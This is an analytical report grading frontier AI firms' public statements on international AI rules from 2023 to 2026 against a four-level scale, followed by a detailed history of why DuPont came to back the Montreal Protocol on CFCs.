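# Conditions under which frontier AI firms might again favor binding international rules

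## What frontier AI firms have said about international rules, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI firms are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Where governments regulate them, they do so mainly through national law. A binding international rule would instead be a duty that states accept under international law and then enforce on the firms they govern.

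The firms' attitude to international rules has changed twice since 2023. That year, the leaders of OpenAI asked for an international authority over the most advanced AI. In 2025 most of the firms pressed the US government for fewer constraints. Starting in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic again asked for international standards, and by September they wanted ways to coordinate the pace of development. But a company that asks governments to agree on how to test a model is asking for much less than a treaty that inspectors could enforce against it.

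DuPont, the American chemical company, was the largest maker of CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, which destroy the ozone layer). It resisted controls for years, then came to support the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted CFCs. Whether AI firms might likewise come to support binding international rules depends partly on how far they have already moved in that direction, and measuring that requires defining some terms.

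### Treaties, standards, forums and pledges

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. It affects companies indirectly. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, the United States promised to cut CFCs, so it had to make DuPont and other manufacturers cut them. Many treaties also provide for verification, in which outsiders check whether a party is keeping to the agreement.

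A technical standard is an agreed way of testing, measuring or building something, such as a common test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. It binds no one until a law or contract requires it. A standards forum is a body where governments and experts, and sometimes companies, develop these standards. One example is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate financial regulation. It has no legal power over its members, so its recommendations take effect only when national regulators adopt them.

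A voluntary pledge is weaker still, because the firm that makes it can rewrite it or break it with little at risk beyond its reputation. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen firms promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below limits they set themselves.

AI executives often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose work is partly binding and partly advisory. Its inspectors check nuclear material under safeguards agreements, which bind the states that sign them. Its safety standards for nuclear plants are mostly advice, which each state may or may not write into law. "An IAEA for AI" could therefore mean inspectors with legal rights of entry or a set of guidance documents, and a firm that uses the phrase has not committed itself to either.

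### Four levels of support

A firm's position can go this far:

1. A general appeal for cooperation, with no particular body, text or duty in view.
2. Support for shared standards or a forum, without legal duties.
3. Support for matching national laws that governments agree between them. The firm would face legal duties from its own government, and its foreign rivals would face similar ones from theirs.
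4. Support for treaty duties, with verification, that bind the firm itself.

Level 3 is the first level at which the rule is law. At level 4, the firm's home government also can no longer relax the rule on its own, and foreigners can check compliance.

A grade on this scale depends on the international mechanism a firm proposes, not on the analogy it uses or the domestic rules it supports. Domestic positions are excluded because a company can ask for a strict American law and no international rules, a distinction that matters a lot in 2026.

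### The appeals of 2023 and the retreat of 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed an American agency that would license the most capable models. He also said the United States should lead in setting international standards, a level 2 proposal, and cited the IAEA as evidence that this was possible.

Six days later, Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went much further in an essay, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would have to answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also raised the possibility of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities. Inspection and restrictions on the developer itself amount to level 4, though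 the essay never used the word "treaty".

But they thought the world would need this "eventually". The authority was for superintelligence, which nobody had built, and they wanted no such regulation for models below the threshold. A firm gives up little by endorsing a duty that falls on none of its products. Still, the proposal is the most far-reaching design in the record, which counts against describing 2026 as a new high point. By July 2026 Anthropic had also backed the idea of an international AI watchdog. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) mentions this in passing but doesn't give a date.

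By March 2025, the firms' focus had shifted, and their comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan dealt mostly with American competitiveness. OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. Anthropic wanted federal testing of models for national security risks and tighter export controls on chips. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules for frontier models, but it asked Washington to work with allied countries on international standards for advanced AI, which is a level 2 request. A firm can oppose new constraints and favor common standards in the same document, because a company that sells in many countries would rather meet one standard than a different one in each.

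Anthropic's other statements that year show how a safety-minded firm talked about the rest of the world. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic called for "greater focus and urgency" and said the next summit should address subjects including the risks of AI and the need for democracies to keep the lead. This is a general appeal, which is level 1 on the scale. In June, its co-founder Jack Clark warned in written testimony to a House of Representatives committee that AI infrastructure would move overseas, as solar panel and battery production had. As a remedy, he proposed closing the loopholes in chip controls on China, and he thanked the committee for its work on smuggling (Clark, 2025). Export controls have international effects, but they restrict a rival without binding the firm that recommends them, so they do not count on the scale.

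### May to July 2026: a forum, and a request for tools

The turn came on 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). He said the body could resemble the IAEA, and that one way to start would be to connect the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other countries are creating. Such a network can produce shared tests and guidance, but it imposes no legal duties. The proposal therefore counts as level 2, although the comparison to the IAEA suggests level 4.

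In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called first for American regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. Abroad, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies that would coordinate these policies, share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards.

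This is level 3, because the duties are legal and governments would align them so that firms could comply with "compatible standards". Amodei ruled out anything higher for the time being, since each nation in the coalition would keep "full authority over its own affairs". But he thought more aggressive measures might become necessary if the most powerful systems came to look less like airplanes and more like weaponizable nuclear material, which he said could happen "perhaps relatively soon". He did not specify those measures.

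On 17 June the idea of a forum reached heads of government at the G7 summit in France, where Altman was the first chief executive to speak at a long lunch with Trump and other leaders. Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta also attended. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Lehane afterwards described "a coalescing" around a space where democratic countries could see "if there's a way to establish some type of standards". According to an OpenAI official, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared such a forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. The proposal is level 2, and tentative even for that level. Lehane's description of the G7 version did not include China, which had been a prospective member in May. He also tied the standards to "continued access to the frontier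 models", which governments badly wanted, days after Washington had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

Altman turned the pitch into a proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July, calling for "a US-led international forum that establishes accepted standards", analyses capabilities and risks impartially, and makes the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". He also thought the forum could serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against unsafe racing. His proposal is firmer than the talk at the G7 because exclusion from the best models would be a real penalty, but it would not impose a legal duty. SiliconANGLE pointed out that enforcement is an open question, because outsiders can barely see into the data centres where frontier models are trained, whereas inspectors can walk around an enrichment plant. Brookings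 Institution analysts saw the same problem and advised the G7 to accept the industry's offer only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. That condition would raise the forum from level 2, where Altman's article leaves it, to level 3 or beyond.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reproduced in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. The signatories wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing. They did not ask anyone to slow down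 now, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The employee petition comes close to a company position, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei signed it and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI also endorsed it, its chief scientist signed it, and Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and Google DeepMind.

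The petition is hard to grade, but level 2 seems right. The signatories asked for a specific joint product, which is more than a general appeal, but that product is a capacity governments might never use. Much of the petition's broad support came from asking only for this capacity, since people who disagree about whether to slow down can agree that it would be good to know how.

### September 2026: from standards to pace

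On 9 September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules for the few frontier laboratories. In the meantime, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Lehane also proposed voluntary industry standards, starting with monitoring models for misbehaviour. Internationally, OpenAI would push for "compatible international approaches" to testing what models can do, handling the risks, keeping humans in charge, and deciding when developers should slow down or halt.

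Lehane called for "mandatory" rules in the United States and "compatible" ones abroad. He also wrote that governments should establish shared safety bars for slowing or stopping, and that OpenAI was "increasingly convinced" international standards would be necessary. A mandatory American law and a compatible foreign one would together closely resemble level 3, but the piece falls just short because Lehane did not ask governments to commit to each other to pass those laws.

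A few days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) offered the fullest plan of any of these executives. He had concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly because of a serious incident that summer and AI's growing role in building its own successors. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

The first step is **embedded evaluators**. Each frontier firm would give a team from an independent evaluator such as METR the kind of ongoing access that employees have. The team would check that the firm keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and called on governments to require it of its competitors. Amodei regarded it as the key to verifying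 any promise about the pace of development. That is plausible, since outsiders would find it hard to check whether a laboratory is limiting its progress. But admitting evaluators voluntarily falls short of accepting inspectors whom the firm cannot refuse.

The next step is democratic coordination, in which firms in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to release better products more slowly resembles a cartel.

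The last part of the plan is **global coordination**. Amodei asked only that the United States and other democracies "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. If the attempt succeeded and produced a treaty, that would be level 4.

Together, the steps amount to level 3: legal requirements at home, government-backed limits on pace among democracies, and talks with everyone else. Karpf, a critic who doubts that the industry should police itself at all, reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both responded favourably.

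On 23 September Altman and Amodei presented their requests to the UN Security Council. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and for assessing their risks. He also wanted fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about new threats. Altman's requests, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), are all level 2.

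Amodei went further, proposing narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for states to evaluate and verify the capabilities of frontier models. He also urged governments to "establish common standards" for testing and for loss of control and misuse, as reported in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The ban may well be a treaty commitment in form, but it would constrain Anthropic little, because the Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited developing such weapons by any means since the 1970s and no frontier firm sells them. Verification of model capabilities would burden a developer much more, because foreign officials might want to inspect its models. Level 3 is a fair grade for the package, which the US delegation rejected on the spot.

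The CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Council that their companies would slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had also released new models in the week or so since their calls for pacing. Pacing allows for releases, so this isn't quite hypocrisy, but it does show how little companies give up by stating support before any rule exists.

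### November and December 2026: no pause, or a pause on terms

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing of the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems). The speed limits would require a company to wait before using a new frontier model to work on the next one. Amodei wants the law to set that wait at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing a Reuters report.

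Nearly all the detail is domestic. Internationally, Amodei restated his third step, now as coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". The position stays at level 3, but it is now much clearer what the matching laws would have to contain.

A week later, headlines said Amodei backed a pause after all. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, which would be level 4 by any reading. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), he doubted that such an agreement could last and preferred other ways of slowing development worldwide, including national regulation and chip controls. These positions are not necessarily contradictory, since he could think a freeze infeasible and still say on what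 terms he would accept one. His statement should not be counted as a request for a treaty, but it does show governments what terms one firm would accept.

### The firms that have said less

OpenAI and Anthropic supply almost everything above, and it would be wrong to write "the industry" where the evidence covers two companies.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, went to the G7 lunch, and its head of AI safety and alignment signed the July statement, as did Meta's chief scientist. These choices by senior people suggest that such views are at least respectable inside both firms, but they don't show what Google or Meta would accept as a company. Hassabis has gone further in his own name. In early 2025 he spoke of pairing an international research centre for advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with a monitoring body like the IAEA.

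The evidence on xAI conflicts. thezvi wrote that xAI was the one conspicuous absence from the July signatures, but Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* lists xAI employees among the signatories, along with people from Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Names were still being added after the first day, which may explain the difference. Musk's approving reply to Amodei is better evidence of where xAI's owner stands, though it is hard to judge how much weight to give his approval of someone else's plan. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul pledge in 2024, but that was a voluntary promise about its own conduct and doesn't show what Zhipu would want from a treaty.

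| Firm | Date | Request | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 May 2023 | American lead in setting international standards, alongside a US licensing agency | 2 |
| OpenAI | 22 May 2023 | "Eventually", an international authority that can inspect, audit and restrict projects above a threshold | 4, deferred |
| Anthropic | February 2025 | "Greater focus and urgency" at AI summits | 1 |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Voluntary federal partnership and relief from state laws; no binding international rule | None |
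| Google | March 2025 | US work with allied countries on standards for advanced AI | 2 |
| OpenAI | 13 May 2026 | US-led global body with China as a member, built by linking AI safety institutes | 2 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Coalition of democracies with binding national rules and "compatible standards" | 3 |
| OpenAI | 17 June 2026 | Forum of democratic countries to seek "some type of standards" | 2 |
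| OpenAI | 1 July 2026 | "US-led international forum", with access to the technology for those who follow its rules | 2 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsing their employees | 28 July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing | 2 |
| OpenAI | 9 September 2026 | Mandatory US law; "compatible international approaches", including on when to slow or stop | 2, close to 3 |
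| Anthropic | September 2026 | Embedded evaluators, democratic coordination on pace, attempted global coordination | 3 |
| OpenAI | 23 September 2026 | Common standards, incident reporting and secure channels | 2 |
| Anthropic | 23 September 2026 | Narrow agreements such as a ban on AI-built biological weapons; verification of capabilities; common standards | 3 |
| Anthropic | 30 November 2026 | Five-part frontier law; coordination with China alongside export controls; no pause | 3 |
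| Anthropic | Reported 7 December 2026 | A pause only as a verifiable global freeze that includes China | 4, conditional |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | June to September 2026 | Attendance, employees' signatures or an owner's approval | Not graded |
| Zhipu | May 2024 | Voluntary pledge at Seoul | Not graded |

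## Why DuPont came to support a binding ozone treaty

In September 1986 DuPont called for a treaty to limit CFCs while it was still selling them, a step no frontier AI firm has yet taken with its own products. For the previous twelve years it had argued that governments should wait for better science. When it changed its mind, nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and DuPont had no full range of replacements ready to sell. It changed its position mostly because of what it expected the US government and its European rivals to do, and how it expected the market for CFC replacements to develop.

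### A cheap product loses its largest market, 1974 to 1984

DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon. They don't burn, are barely toxic and cost little, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history written with the help of company officials. But CFCs were a minor business for DuPont, bringing in about 2% of its revenue and employing 0.9% of its staff in the mid-1980s, according to figures quoted in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023).

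In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up intact to the stratosphere and break down there, releasing chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. This was a theory, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

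DuPont and other producers paid for atmospheric research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A company spokesman warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people. DuPont also promised in a June 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed a danger to health. *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study, notes that about two weeks later a trade magazine quoted the chairman as calling the ozone-depletion theory "a science fiction tale".

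Consumers acted against CFCs before regulators did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays. Other brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols. Canada and the Scandinavian countries did the same, but most of Europe did not, and producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem kept supplying CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that US producers lost 20% of the global market because of the American ban.

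It also left them with more factories than they needed. This spare capacity kept DuPont from raising prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade, and forced it to give large customers big discounts. DuPont cut its manufacturing costs, but not enough to restore the old profitability. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* still calls the business a reliable source of profit, though with below-average margins.

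In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending controls to the other uses of CFCs. To resist this, DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, which argued that any further controls should be international. No international controls were in prospect at the time, so this was an argument against American action. It shows that a firm can ask for a global rule because it does not expect one.

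The pressure on DuPont then eased because the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the new Reagan administration disliked regulation. DuPont stopped funding its search for alternatives. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

### From the ozone hole to the treaty, 1985 to 1987

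In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been collapsing every spring. Models had predicted a slow, slight decline, and no one knew for certain what was causing such a large, rapid loss. That uncertainty hardly mattered politically, because a "hole" alarmed the public in a way that a trend never had. By 1986 environmental groups were demanding a complete phase-out within ten years, and EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

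That June, Joe Steed, environmental manager of the Freon division, and Mack McFarland, a staff atmospheric scientist, began DuPont's own assessment of how rising production would affect ozone. The company's case for waiting had depended partly on world output staying below its 1974 peak. By the mid-1980s, demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had made up for the lost aerosol sales, and DuPont expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely. Steed and McFarland used models and assumptions similar to those in a World Meteorological Organization report from the previous year, and found that this growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. They concluded that production should rise no further, and senior management agreed.

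Steed was also convinced of the political case for a limit. He and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. Because Steed was one of the two men who brought management the scientific case, it is hard to say which case persuaded the company.

DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its change of position in September 1986, then announced its own straight afterwards. In DuPont's statement, Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division, wrote that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. But he added that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and might not be able to for decades, so "it now would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions". Glas wrote that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", and he backed a protocol under the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement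 on the ozone layer that governments had concluded the year before. This position falls at or just below level 4 on the four-level scale used for AI firms, because DuPont wanted treaty limits on its own product but did not mention verification in the statement.

DuPont wanted a cap. Customers in growing industries would not design new equipment around a chemical whose supply might run short, so even a cap would tend to lead to the chemical's eventual replacement, and Maxwell and Briscoe say the producers knew this. DuPont had also said that, with the right incentives, alternatives could reach the market in volume in about five years. That estimate greatly strengthened the case for a full phase-out. The EPA and environmental groups wanted one within a decade, while DuPont would have preferred 20 to 30 years.

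The European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and was trying to use regulation to force them out of the market. They reluctantly came to accept a limit, provided it allowed some growth.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs over roughly a decade. This was more than DuPont had asked for and much less than the EPA had sought. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join and allowed for a later ban on trade in goods made with CFCs, so a producer could not escape the limits by operating from one of those countries. This protection mattered to DuPont, whose support had depended on assurances from US officials that the terms would give European producers no competitive advantage.

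### What DuPont stood to gain

DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two most common CFCs. An international team of experts convened by the EPA in 1987 estimated that they would cost 3 to 5 times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). Even at five times the price, DuPont could have sold half the volume and taken in two and a half times the revenue, though each kilogram would also have cost far more to make.

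Margins were likely to be higher on CFC substitutes because fewer companies could make them. CFCs were a commodity that many firms knew how to produce. The substitutes required complicated chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which favored a few large companies with strong research departments. DuPont thought it would do well among them because it had a record of developing chemicals and had already done some limited work on the substitutes.

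No customer would pay five times as much for a refrigerant while the old one remained on sale. DuPont acknowledged this in a 1986 statement, saying that neither the market nor regulation "has provided the needed incentives". If governments restricted CFCs, however, buyers could afford to switch, because the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner. Manufacturers worried more about having to scrap equipment that still worked, and a slow timetable dealt with most of that worry.

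DuPont also had to consider what would happen without a treaty. It could no longer count on the relative freedom of the early 1980s. It expected an American law that would force a faster phase-out and leave ICI and Atochem alone, as the aerosol ban had done. Compared with that, a weaker rule that applied to everyone was attractive even before counting any profit from substitutes. (How far this reasoning holds for firms in general is the subject of the next section.)

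Scarcity was another possible source of profit for DuPont. When governments limit the supply of something people still need, its price tends to rise, and existing producers collect the difference. The EPA projected that the five American producers would make about $7 billion this way, according to *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, an August 1988 article in The Christian Science Monitor. The article also reported that DuPont's CFC profits rose by 50% in 1987. The treaty's limits cannot have directly caused that rise, because the treaty did not come into force until January 1989. DuPont said it was holding prices down to keep customers who would later buy the substitutes.

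### The phase-out of 1988, and what DuPont did not foresee

In February 1988, after the treaty was signed, three senators reminded DuPont of its 1970s promise to stop producing CFCs if they proved harmful. Heckert, by then chairman, refused in early March, saying the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont end nearly all CFC production, and on 24 March the company announced that it would phase CFCs out entirely. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* called this "a dramatic reversal". Company officials denied that the senators' letter had influenced them.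 They skipped the office of Robert Stafford, the senator behind the letter, when they went round the Senate to explain the new policy.

Accounts differ on how much of a reversal DuPont's 1988 announcement was. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had effectively chosen its course in 1986 and only sped up in 1988. A manager at ICI took the same view at the time. Falkner gives the announcement more weight. The panel's report prescribed no policy, and DuPont could have kept defending the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise, as most CFC users did. Its endorsement of a complete phase-out split the industry and made tougher rules politically possible. There was also some competition among producers for credit, and DuPont's vice-president for external affairs argued that another producer would announce first if the company hesitated.

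The rules then tightened quickly. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to go faster, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline to the end of 1995. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the treaty's members moved the deadline for most CFCs up to 1996.

By then DuPont had learned that supporting a rule did not give it control over the details. In 1990 Congress had imposed a windfall tax on CFCs, which took some of the money producers stood to make from scarcity. For DuPont, the limits on its substitutes were worse. It had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone. Its representatives told Congress that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in HCFCs. Congress restricted the chemicals anyway and scheduled an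 eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used. The other substitutes, HFCs, contain no chlorine and so spare the ozone layer, but environmental groups soon objected that they are strong greenhouse gases.

DuPont lost some of its CFC customers. Electronics makers had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and these sales were the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. The company expected them to wait for a replacement that would work in their existing machines, but in January 1988 AT&T announced a water-based cleaner that cleaned as well as CFC-113, and other firms changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, according to Falkner. European aerosol makers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs.

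According to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15% of the uses that once relied on ozone-depleting chemicals moved to other fluorinated chemicals in the long run. The rest switched to different technologies, shrank as leaks were reduced, or ended. DuPont and its peers did keep most of the market for large refrigeration and air-conditioning systems, the part they had wanted most. Still, the market that regulation created for substitutes was much smaller than the one it destroyed, at least by volume.

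### Were the substitutes ready?

According to a popular account, DuPont's choice was easy because the company already had safe alternatives and the treaty cost it nothing. Dialogue Earth makes the case more carefully, reporting that DuPont identified the compound HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976, patented a way of making it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time the treaty was signed.

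These facts are compatible with a product that was still years from sale. Chemists had known most of the candidate molecules for decades, but they lacked toxicity data, an affordable way to manufacture at scale, and equipment that would run on the new compounds. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production, but using it widely in place of the main refrigerant would have required redesigned equipment. In March 1988, HFC-134a still had to pass health and environmental tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. That September, DuPont set 1990 as the date for commercial production, the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone* reported. Its first HFC refrigerants went on sale in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*. Glas's 1986 estimate of about five years proved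 accurate.

DuPont's research budget supports the same conclusion. According to Edward Parson's 2003 history of the ozone negotiations, which Dugoua draws on, manufacturers abandoned their substitute programs around 1981 because they had calculated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation coming. DuPont restarted its work in 1986, but until 1988 its spending on substitutes, as a share of CFC sales, was less than half the company's typical rate of research spending. Falkner reports that the budget then rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, the largest effort in the industry. The low spending before the treaty suggests that DuPont was not certain the investment would pay off, and the large increase afterward suggests that it did not yet have a finished substitute.

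It is unclear how much DuPont invested in CFC substitutes in the 1970s. Falkner puts the total for the second half of the decade at about $70 million, but another estimate, of $3 million to $4 million a year, implies less than a third of that. DuPont then let the work lapse for about five years. If the higher figure is right, it still entered 1986 with a substantial head start.

Dugoua used patents to test whether the treaty increased innovation in CFC substitutes. She counted the US patents, by year of application, that mentioned each of 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared these with patents on industrial air pollutants that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. If patenting on substitutes rose after 1987 and patenting on the comparison chemicals did not, the treaty would be a likely cause.

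Before 1987 the substitutes attracted about five patents per molecule per year, and the trend was flat. From 1988 to 1992 each gained roughly 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. A second method treats the 14 molecules as one and compares them with a blend of other chemicals, weighted to match their earlier patent history. It gives a smaller increase of about 135%.

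She also looked for signs that companies had been hiding inventions. Secrecy was difficult because producers had to test each compound with their customers, and risky because a competitor could patent the invention first. Once the treaty was signed, companies had no reason to wait, so hidden inventions should have produced a burst of patent applications in late 1987. Monthly applications rose only gradually, and most of the patents from DuPont and its American rival Allied date from 1989 or later. However, the two companies filed a few applications within weeks of the signing that later inventors cited heavily, which suggests that they were ahead on some techniques.

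The study is limited as evidence about DuPont because it measures the combined effect of everything that followed from the treaty, including the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992, and cannot show what managers believed in 1986. Still, it makes it hard to argue that DuPont already had a finished substitute. The company had promising candidates and good reason to think it could develop them.

The original CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, which contradicts another common story, that DuPont backed a ban because its patents were running out and it wanted to sell something new. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry played no part, and Andersen and colleagues trace a version of the story to people who denied the ozone science. Patents on the substitutes are a more serious consideration. C2ES's *Technological Change Production Sector Under Montreal Protocol* (2015)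 says that a few multinationals at first controlled the processes for making HFCs, which would have supported high prices. It adds that the processes patented in response to the 1974 warning were more than a decade old by 1987, and that other companies later patented their own. Any monopoly DuPont hoped for would therefore have depended largely on new inventions.

### Profit, science or fear of domestic law

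DuPont said it changed its position because of the science. Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's view had evolved with the best available evidence. Another official told Congress that in the week of the 1988 decision, nobody had discussed its effect on the company's finances. This explanation has some support, since both changes of position came soon after a new scientific assessment, and McFarland's work gave management a reason to trust the results.

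But the science was still far from conclusive in 1986. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later described the treaty to the Senate as a response to "speculative future dangers" (Benedick 2005). DuPont still saw no immediate hazard, but it now treated uncertainty as a reason to set a limit rather than a reason to wait, as it had in 1980. Renewed growth in production is a plausible reason for that change, though European producers had access to the same research and remained opposed. Their governments had never banned CFC aerosols, and the producers had less to fear from regulators at home.

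Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's support mainly by profit, but this leaves the timing unclear. Margins on CFCs had been poor since the late 1970s, and DuPont had identified possible substitutes by then. If the prospect of a new market had been enough, DuPont could have lobbied for the ban that the EPA was proposing in 1980, but it organized the opposition. Falkner also rejects a purely economic account. He thinks the treaty was very much a second-best solution for producers that had fought regulation for more than ten years and then paid heavily to convert.

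Fear of domestic law accounts for the timing better than either rival explanation. Between 1984 and 1986, US regulation became more likely, and DuPont had already seen what happened when the United States acted alone. The same fear explains why the company insisted that the treaty bind Europeans. It does not explain why DuPont gave way when it had fought off the EPA a few years earlier. The substitutes help explain that. They gave DuPont something to sell afterwards, so it could lose the argument over CFCs without losing the business.

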